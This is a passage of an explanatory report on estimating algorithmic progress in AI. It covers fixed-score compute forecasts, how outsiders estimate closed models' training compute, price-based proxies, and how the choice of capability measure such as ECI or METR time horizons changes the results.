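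### Two forecasts for September 2026

Both researchers forecast the smallest training compute with which any model would have reached a score of 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight Chinese model released on 29 September 2025. It scored 65.9, and Epoch estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied yearly fall |
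|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13× |

Scher and Shah disagreed much less than their exchange suggests. Shah accepted Scher's data and choice of model without checking them, and said he expected the real rate of catch-up to be slower than his forecast implies. They differ most on the old estimate of 3× a year. At that rate, the smallest model would need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is inside Scher's interval but outside Shah's.

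The date has passed, but nobody can score the forecasts exactly as written, because Artificial Analysis has since revised its index and a score of 65 no longer represents the same performance. Shah assumed the index would behave predictably over the year, and Scher expected its contents to change.

An evaluator could get around this by running the ten benchmarks of the 2025 version on the small, efficient models released since then. Alternatively, it could use DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the current index as the threshold, although the new mix of tasks might favour newer models. Either way, it would need good compute estimates for the smallest models that qualify. A result near 2 × 10²³ FLOP would support both forecasters. Only a result inside one forecaster's interval and outside the other's would favour one over the other.

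### The same test on Epoch's capability scale

In an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho's team ran a similar test using bands 0.3 units wide on their capability scale instead of a minimum score. Within each band, they tracked the models that used less training compute than any before them. In the ten bands with enough data, compute fell by 2× to 400× per year, with a median of 10×.

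Small changes in where a band begins can change the result a lot. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300×, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10×, and that shift of 0.1 units is only about two months of progress at the frontier. The ten results are also far from independent because the bands overlap.

The width of the bands also causes error. With k at 0.168, a model at the bottom of a band needs about 6× less compute than one at the top, even if the methods are identical. If the first model in a band is near the top and a later, smaller one is near the bottom, the fit includes the difference in its estimate of progress. Narrower bands would reduce this error but leave fewer models in each.

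To hold compute fixed, the team then chose a training budget, took all the models within a factor of √2 of it, and measured how fast the best capability in that group rose. Across 19 budgets, from about 10²³ to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4. At the average Llama slope, 0.4 units corresponds to about 11× in compute, close to the median of 10× from the bands. The main method gave 0.3 units and 6×.

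Scher thinks the team was wrong to put the direct test in an appendix, because it uses more models than their main method, which takes k from only 12. He is right that the sample is larger, but that doesn't help much if each line is still fitted to only a handful of models. The direct test is useful mainly because its errors have different causes from the main method's. It doesn't depend on Llama's compute slope, and its median is still well above 3×.

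Annualising is less of a problem when a comparison spans several years. Ho's newsletter for Epoch AI compares GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model it released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The newsletter converts this difference into compute using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, and estimates algorithmic progress at 2× to 5× a year.

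That conversion again depends on a compute slope. Like the pooled slope, this one comes from models released at different dates, so it is probably too steep, which would make the estimate too low. The test also ends in 2025, and its average includes years before reasoning models existed, when progress may have been slower. Ho's own best guess for recent software progress, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

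### Why these lines say little about the frontier

A trend line at a fixed score can begin only after some developer has reached that score. From then on, it tracks only developers who are catching up, often with the help of distillation. Fewer developers have caught up at higher scores, and none have at the highest. At a score of 65, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the only record-setting model in Scher's main data, so he could not fit a line.

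Removing inefficiency in the first model to reach a score also counts as later progress. If xAI used ten times as much compute as it needed for Grok 3, the next developer can reach that score with a tenth of the compute without improving on the best methods available when Grok 3 came out. That helps smaller developers catch up, but it doesn't make the next record-setting model any better.

Holding compute fixed comes closer to measuring frontier progress than holding the score fixed. But most of the 19 compute budgets are far smaller than what leading developers use, and developers working at those budgets can also learn from larger models. The two largest budgets, both around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, are the most relevant. Estimated progress at both was 1.2 units a year, three times the median, but each estimate is based on only three models.

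### Prices as a substitute for compute

Developers of closed models publish their prices, so an analyst can find the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date and measure how fast that cost falls. This tracks the cost of running models rather than training them, so it is at best a rough substitute for training compute.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per question. For the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

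Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell for close to what they cost to run because any company can host them. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3× a year. They attribute this to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. The rate also depended on the score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, costs fell 31× a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7× in the lowest.

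The 3× matches the older estimate for pre-training, but it measures a different quantity. Developers usually enlarge a model and its training data together, so training compute grows with the square of the model's size, while the compute needed per token of output grows in proportion to it. Training compute would therefore have fallen about 9× if the whole 3× came from smaller models matching larger ones, but not at all if it came from running the same models more efficiently. We can't tell from prices alone which happened.

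More recent figures are higher. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of a given score on five benchmarks fell 13× a year. This figure includes the effects of hardware and profit margins, so it is comparable to the 5× to 10× rather than the 3×. In the paper's most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold drop in under 18 months.

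The cost of reaching a score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, at a rate of 75× a year, and slowed to 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Much of the early fall could therefore be shrinking profit margins, so that period may be the least informative for an outsider trying to infer technical progress.

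The estimated fall in prices also depends on which prices an analyst counts. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used posted prices for 3,208 models rather than only the lowest price for reaching each score. Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices fell by at most about 2× a year. The price of a completed task showed no clear fall, because reasoning models used more tokens as tokens became cheaper.

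## How well can outsiders estimate a closed model's training compute?

The subtraction and the fixed-score lines both depend on compute figures that developers of closed models don't publish. Most analysts take these figures from Epoch AI's database, which lists more than 3,700 models. When a developer describes its model, data and hardware, two separate calculations of training compute can agree to within 10%. For a closed model, the estimate may be off by a factor of 30 in either direction.

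### Counting operations or chips

The most reliable method counts the arithmetic directly:

training compute = operations per token × number of training tokens

Running one token forward through a language model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. The total of about six operations per parameter per token gives the 6 × N × D formula used earlier. Some recent models use only part of the network for each token, so analysts count only the active parameters for those models.

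Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its database documentation, applies this method to the original Transformer, the translation model whose design most language models now follow. Adding up the operations in each layer gives 3.1 × 10⁸ for one token's forward pass, or 9.3 × 10⁸ with the backward pass. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens, so the total is about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 6 × N × D shortcut would give an estimate over a third higher, because many of this small model's parameters are in lookup tables that take no arithmetic to read.

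The other direct method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI uses the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model. OpenAI reported that training the large version took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an Nvidia chip that can do 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

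Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B to estimate its training compute with both methods. According to Epoch AI, 1.72 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation come to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting operations for 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9% more.

Outsiders use the same hardware formula for closed models, but they have to guess the inputs. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on secondhand reporting to estimate which chips OpenAI used and for how long.

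### Working back from spending or prices

Companies disclose more about their total resources than about any one model, so an analyst can also work downwards:

training compute = company's total compute × share used for one training run

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the first term from companies' disclosures of power capacity, financial filings, analysts' figures and studies of data centres. Its estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is the equivalent of about 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so this many chips could do about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

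That is the most compute Anthropic could have used for one model in three months, and the real figure seems to be far lower. Sam McCandlish gave 10²⁶ FLOP as the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which is under 3% of that maximum. The rest of the capacity goes to experiments, other models and customers. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half for serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. An outsider who knows a company's total compute to within a factor of two may therefore still misestimate one model's training compute by a factor of ten or more.

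Serving price and speed give clues to a model's size, because larger models need more arithmetic for each token they produce and so tend to be slower and more expensive. If an analyst assumes from the price that a model has 200 billion active parameters, and that it was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the counting formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model is really half that size and was trained on half as much data, the true figure is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the two twofold errors make the estimate four times too high. Prices also include profit margins that outsiders don't know, and outsiders can't infer the amount of training data from either price or speed.

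### Why a score can't supply the compute

When details about a model are scarce, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models for which both are known. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. Epoch AI uses many benchmarks to reduce noise and also considers what is known about the developer's resources.

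Inferring a closed model's training compute from its capability can be a reasonable way to guess how large the model is, but an analyst can't use that estimate to measure algorithmic progress. Suppose the reference models lie on the line capability = k × ln(compute) + b. The analyst estimates the closed model's compute by putting its capability into this equation and solving for compute. Subtracting k × ln(compute) from the model's capability then returns the same b, so the estimated algorithmic progress relative to the reference models is zero, whatever methods the developer used.

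For example, a closed model might be trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and gain 0.3 units of capability from better methods. With k at 0.168, the reference models would need about six times as much compute to match it. The analyst would therefore estimate about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, mistaking the whole gain from better methods for extra compute.

For leading models of 2024, Epoch AI limited the comparison to models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better. Using more recent reference models in this way improves the guesses about compute, but an algorithmic progress trend calculated from them would still show how quickly the reference models had improved, not the closed ones.

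Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how benchmarks relate to compute, and it records each model's estimation method so that analysts can exclude such estimates. Estimates that combine scores with other evidence are harder to deal with because they are only partly circular. Inferring compute from scores may also help explain why outsiders have overestimated Claude's compute, as McCandlish says they have. If Anthropic's methods improved faster than those behind the reference models, anyone judging its compute by its models' scores would overestimate it.

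### Confidence labels and missing models

Epoch AI gives each record a confidence label that represents a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of about 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The label applies to the least certain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate can be more precise than the label indicates.

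Epoch AI can rate a training compute estimate "Confident" even if it had to assume the utilisation, since utilisation usually falls within a narrow range. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is only "Likely" because its developers reported a week of training on one V100 but not the number format or which of the chip's circuits they used, which could change the estimate fourfold. GPT-4's estimate is "Speculative". According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, some estimates with this rating come from leaks, partial hardware information or benchmark scores, while others rely on vague statements from the developer, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

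The highest plausible value for a "Speculative" estimate is almost a thousand times the lowest. Training compute takes about four years to grow that much at the pace Epoch AI reports.

Epoch AI has a training compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database (38%) and a utilisation record for only 63. Its count of frontier models can't show how many leading models lack an estimate, because it defines the frontier by training compute and a model needs an estimate to be counted. Scher's data on catch-up progress give a rough idea of how many leading models had estimates in late 2025. Only four models with a compute estimate scored 65 or more on the Artificial Analysis index. Two of those estimates were rated "Likely" or better, including one rated "Confident".

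### What developers have begun to disclose

Leading developers publish little about their closed models, but several released new figures in late 2026, partly because they were discussing how to pace the development of more capable models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pre-training loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures mattered more.

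Anthropic followed on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which notes that laboratories rarely share such data. The curve goes back to the first Claude and includes three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

These curves give outsiders a new measure of capability, but they don't show how much compute produced it. When the loss falls, an outsider can't tell how much of the fall came from a larger training run. The loss also covers only pre-training.

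McCandlish's statement, made around the same time, does concern compute. He later clarified that his ceiling includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But he didn't list the models below that ceiling, some of which advanced the frontier. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov, who writes regularly about AI compute, argued that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

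Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers also report how they allocate compute. Regular reports would narrow down the share that goes to training, although a training total would still cover several models. Bachler (2026), writing with two colleagues at the data publisher Our World in Data, argues in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies should have to report their computing power. Ritchie (2026), one of those colleagues, asks in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* for the compute behind each model and points out that companies already have these numbers. Reporting them would replace most of the guesswork described above.

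### How fast has compute grown?

The subtraction uses growth in compute rather than its level, and outsiders know the growth rate somewhat better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), or about 10,000-fold in all.

Training costs have risen 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49× a year, which together imply that training compute has grown 5.2× a year. Epoch AI estimates training costs largely from the hardware each run used, so an error in the hardware figures could affect both this result and the compute growth estimate it appears to confirm.

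Company spending is a better check because it comes partly from financial disclosures. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) also found that OpenAI's spending was growing 3× a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a dollar bought 1.49× as much computing power each year as the year before, compute would have grown about 6× a year at Anthropic and 4.5× a year at OpenAI. Both companies rent most of their chips, so the price they pay for computing power may have fallen faster or slower than that.

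OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total capacity over several years, which it measured in electrical power. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. After allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17× over the two years, or roughly 4× a year.

These totals don't show how fast individual training runs grew. OpenAI used a larger share of its compute for research in 2024 than in 2025. If that share fell from two-thirds to half, for example, research compute would have grown about 3.4× in 2025 while the total grew 4.5×.

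Epoch AI's 5× trend follows the five models with the most training compute at each date, while the capability trend follows the models with the highest scores. These can be different models, especially if some developers are much more efficient than others. Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. An average since 2020 could easily hide a slowdown like that. A rate of 4× to 5× a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for the whole period, but it may be too high for the most capable models of 2025 and 2026.

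### How errors in compute affect the result

If an analyst overestimates every model's compute threefold, each model's ln(compute) is too high by the same amount, so the estimated yearly growth in compute is still correct. The slope k and the estimated algorithmic progress are also unaffected. Only the level of b changes, by about 0.18 units for every model.

An error in compute estimates cancels out of the growth rate only if it stays the same over time. Suppose an analyst knows the compute of a leading 2023 model but overestimates that of its 2026 successor fivefold. This inflates the estimate of yearly growth by the cube root of five, or 1.7×, so true growth of about 2.6× a year would look like 4.5×. The same can happen when the lead passes from a company whose compute outsiders know well to one whose compute they overestimate.

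With the same inputs as before (0.55 units a year and k = 0.168), effective compute grows about 26× a year. The share of that growth due to better methods depends on the assumed growth in training compute.

| Assumed yearly growth in training compute | Yearly algorithmic progress | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (no growth) | 26× | 100% |
| 2× | 13× | 79% |
| 4.5× | 5.9× | 54% |
| 5× | 5.3× | 51% |
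| 6× | 4.4× | 45% |

Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6× a year for growth in training compute has a modest effect on the estimate of algorithmic progress, which ranges from 6.6× to 4.4× a year. The uncertainty in k matters more. But if the compute used to train the most capable models has recently grown only 2× a year, the estimate more than doubles.

Random errors matter in another way when analysts fit k to models whose compute they have estimated. Such errors spread the models out along the compute axis without changing their scores, which makes the fitted line too flat. Statisticians call this attenuation. If the errors are unrelated to the true compute, then:

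fitted k = true k × V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance of the true ln(compute) across the models, and E is the variance of the errors. If E is a quarter of V, a true k of 0.168 is estimated as 0.134. With compute growth at 4.5×, that raises the implied progress from about 6× a year to about 13×.

The table shows what Epoch AI's labels would mean here if the models' true compute had a standard deviation of a factor of ten and every estimate in the sample had the same label. It treats each label's 90% interval as that of a normal distribution on the log scale.

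| Label on every estimate | Fitted k (true value 0.168) | Implied yearly algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.168 | 5.9× |
| Confident | 0.155 | 7.7× |
| Likely | 0.123 | 20× |
| Speculative | 0.092 | 87× |

This problem hardly affects the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which takes k from Llama models whose compute Meta documented well. It does affect the pooled slope of 0.22 from Ho's team, where it counteracts the upward bias from newer models' better methods.

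The team's regression on both compute and release date is more vulnerable to errors in the compute estimates. Release date already accounts for much of the variation in compute, so the errors make up a larger share of what is left. If the remaining standard deviation is a factor of four rather than ten, "Likely" errors would cut the fitted k by about half instead of 27%. The regression would then attribute some of the effect of compute to release date, its proxy for better methods. That may be one reason it gave progress of about 20× a year when the main method gave 6×.

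When k comes from well-documented models, random errors in the closed models' compute add noise to the trend in b but don't bias it. The noise can be large, since a tenfold error in one model's compute moves its b by 0.39 units, more than a year's change at the rate Ho's team measured.

The fixed-score lines, by contrast, favour underestimates. Suppose ten models took exactly the same compute and all had "Likely" estimates. The lowest estimate would typically be about a ninth of the true figure. If developers released the ten models over a year or two, compute requirements would seem to fall steeply even though they had not changed.

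Scher ran into this problem when he first used Epoch AI's figures uncorrected, and some of his results were as high as 200× a year. He traced them to compute entries he concluded were wrong for a couple of models, including Alibaba's Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B. He then checked the models with the most influence on his lines and corrected some of their figures by hand. He had less reason to check for overestimates, which seldom affect the lines.

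Scher's median result depends heavily on whether the noisier compute estimates are included. With every estimate included, the median line fell 70× a year, compared with 16× in the main results and 13× with only the "Confident" estimates. The weighted mean stayed between 47× and 57× because it leaves out the highest scores, where "Speculative" estimates had the most effect. Stricter filtering makes the compute figures more reliable, but it removes many of the closed models whose progress outsiders want to measure.

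## How much does the choice of capability measure change the answer?

The subtraction also needs a capability trend, which outsiders can estimate more easily than the compute trend because anyone can buy access to a closed model and test it. But they have to choose the tests and how to combine the results into one number, and different choices give quite different estimates of algorithmic progress.

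### Why not use percentage scores?

The simplest measure of capability is the share of questions a model answers correctly. But that share can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it barely changes as models improve if the test is far too hard or easy for them. On a very hard test, a weak model and a much weaker one may both score 0%.

Under the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model that scores 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an expected score of 25% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The expected score is 48% for a model at 145, about 95% at 160 and about 98% at 165. A five-point gain in ECI therefore adds 23 percentage points for a model at 140 but about 3 for a model at 160.

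An analyst who used raw scores would find that the same increase in compute raised capability about eight times as much in the middle of the score range as near the top. Subtracting compute's estimated contribution from the total gain would then overstate the contribution of better methods in some years and understate it in others.

### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks together

ECI avoids this problem by estimating benchmark difficulty and model capability together:

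expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. ARC-AGI has a steep slope, so a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual datasets, is equally difficult but has a shallower slope, so the same rise takes about 35 points.

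Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. Suppose two models take an easy benchmark and one of them also takes a hard one. The easy benchmark shows how the two models compare, and the scores of the model that took both show how much harder the second benchmark is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for every model and benchmark at once, fitting the capabilities, difficulties and slopes so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

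The index has grown from 38 benchmarks and 179 models in the paper to 59 benchmarks and 264 models in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The current method gives a range of plausible values for each model as well as a central estimate. If Epoch AI has scores for a model on the same benchmark under different settings, it uses the highest.

One assumption behind the subtraction is that a single number can describe a model's ability. This works fairly well on average. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the paper's predictions had an average R² of 0.81, where 1 means perfect prediction. But some models are clearly stronger in some areas than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images.

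The other assumption is that equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability. Epoch AI set the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice doesn't affect the estimate because the units cancel out of the formula, but uneven steps would not cancel. The essay *General capability* compares ECI to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions set the size of the steps on both scales, so going from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as going from 85 to 100.

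Analysts measure the compute slope and the capability trend on different parts of the scale. The Llama models used to estimate the compute slope, k, score between 96 and 129 on the current index, but the leading model in September 2026 scored 166. The calculation overstates recent algorithmic progress if a point near 160 represents a smaller real gain than a point near 110, and understates it if the gain is larger.

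The choice of benchmarks also affects the weights. Ho's team points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR begins with tasks rather than test scores. It pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve:

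chance of success = σ(β × (ln(horizon) − ln(task length)))

Each model has its own steepness, β, and its own horizon. A model has a horizon of about two hours if it nearly always completes ten-minute tasks, completes about half of two-hour tasks and rarely completes ten-hour tasks.

Time horizons are easy to interpret, but they have become less reliable for the strongest models, as METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours indicates. METR (2026) reports that none of its roughly 230 tasks takes more than 30 hours. It also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

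Those estimates are noisy, and about 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high on average, since overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list than underestimated ones. This inflates the horizons of the best models.

The note's main example is Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon in March 2026. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but excluding the publicly available tasks reduced this to about 7 hours. Correcting for noise in the task lengths gave 7 hours 38 minutes. Passing more tasks can also lower the estimate. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve and pushing the 50% point further out.

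These errors distort the estimate much less over a long-run trend than they would over six months. The time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 141 days. With the noise-corrected figure, it doubled every 155 days. At an elasticity of 0.454 and compute growth of 4.5× a year, this correction lowers the implied algorithmic progress from about 11× to about 8× a year.

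Newer models exceed what these tasks can measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic. Kinniment and colleagues have since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

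### How well do the measures agree?

Ho's team compared the two measures by using capability scores to predict the log of METR's time horizons. A line fitted to about 60% of the models predicted the rest with an R² of 0.85. Only 18 of the 38 individual benchmarks had enough data for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average would have, even though METR's tasks are also mostly about software.

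The high R² for the combined score is encouraging, but models have improved so much since 2023 that almost any reasonable measures would rank them in a similar order. The subtraction depends on whether the measures rise at the same pace. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained 14 ECI points a year up to the summer of 2026. When it launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. These figures imply a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's 131 days for models released since 2023.

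That match is less independent than it looks, because ECI now includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks. The conversion of 5 points per doubling also comes from comparing the same two measures over part of the same period.

Ho's team also tested how much the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks. They dropped some at random, refitted the model and repeated this 100 times. The median trend was 0.54 capability units a year, close to the main estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. With k at 0.168 and compute growth at 4.5×, that range corresponds to algorithmic progress of 2.9× to 10× a year. But if nearly all the available benchmarks favour the same skills, dropping some at random doesn't reveal that bias.

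### Which model is ahead?

The measures differ more when comparing individual models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led ECI with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Astra also set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but it scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1 with 167.

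At the average slope of the Llama models, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores is equivalent to roughly a fourfold difference in training compute. Judging Astra by mathematics instead of software engineering would therefore make the estimate of OpenAI's compute efficiency about four times as high.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude have done better on software than their overall score would suggest. However, the domain indices can't show whether algorithmic progress has been faster in mathematics or software, because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the main index.

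The leader is different again on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The 2025 version that Scher used was a plain average, which is easy to understand but has the same problem as raw percentages. When models approach full marks on a test, further improvement in that skill adds almost nothing to the average. Replacing old tests with harder ones fixes this, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

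On a 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index, Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, according to the AI company Vellum. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the index. OpenAI's gain from Sol to Astra equaled more than three months of progress at the recent pace on ECI, but there was almost no gain on the Artificial Analysis index to attribute to compute or better methods.

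### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures. For each, it fitted eight possible curves to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted the following six months.

| Measure | Acceleration since 2023? |
|---|---|
| ECI | Yes |
| Log of METR's time horizon | Yes |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| Index based on WeirdML | No |

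On the three measures where progress accelerated, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for earlier models. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line fit the whole period. WeirdML gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, unlike the conditions in which developers have been training recent models. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

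The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics. In both fields a computer can check answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used existing scores on nine benchmarks to estimate time horizons outside METR's own task set. In science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

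Putting these doubling times straight into the subtraction would be a mistake. With the elasticity at 0.454, a doubling time of six months implies progress of about 5× a year, and a doubling time of two months implies about 2,000×. The second figure is not credible, because the elasticity comes mainly from other tasks, and a field in which horizons grow that fast probably also responds more strongly to extra compute.

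Some fields have no meaningful time horizon. METR found that models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so a video's length is a poor measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

### What happens when the tests change

METR's January 2026 update to its task set shows how the choice of tasks affects the estimate. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. The models had not changed, but METR reports that the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different mix of difficulty.

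The next table shows how this affects the subtraction, along with the two ECI trends. It assumes compute grew 4.5× a year throughout.

| Capability trend | Yearly algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| METR's old tasks, since 2023 (165 days) | 6.5× |
| METR's new tasks, since 2023 (131 days) | 16× |
| ECI, non-reasoning models (6 points a year) | 0.8× |
| ECI, reasoning models (14 points a year) | 5× |

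The ECI rows use a slope of 4.5 points per unit of log compute, the average for the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families on the current index. The older slopes for those two families, converted to ECI points, average about 3.8. Combining that older slope with the 14-point trend would give 9× instead of 5×, so the slope has to be measured again whenever the index changes.

A result of 0.8× would mean methods got worse during the non-reasoning period, which is implausible. A likely explanation is that compute for the highest-scoring models grew much less than 4.5× a year. GPT-4 was unusually large when it came out in March 2023, and the next model to beat it on ECI, Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, did so by less than half a point.

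### Should agent tasks count for more?

Many of the benchmarks that Epoch AI has added to ECI test agents, which are models that complete tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Older models are poor at this partly because their developers hardly trained them for it. Adding such benchmarks can therefore lower the scores of older models more than those of newer ones, which makes the trend steeper. If this lowered a 2023 model's score by 0.3 capability units and left a 2026 model's score unchanged, the trend would rise from 0.55 to 0.65 units a year. At the usual k of 0.168, the estimate of algorithmic progress would then rise from 5.9× to almost 11×.

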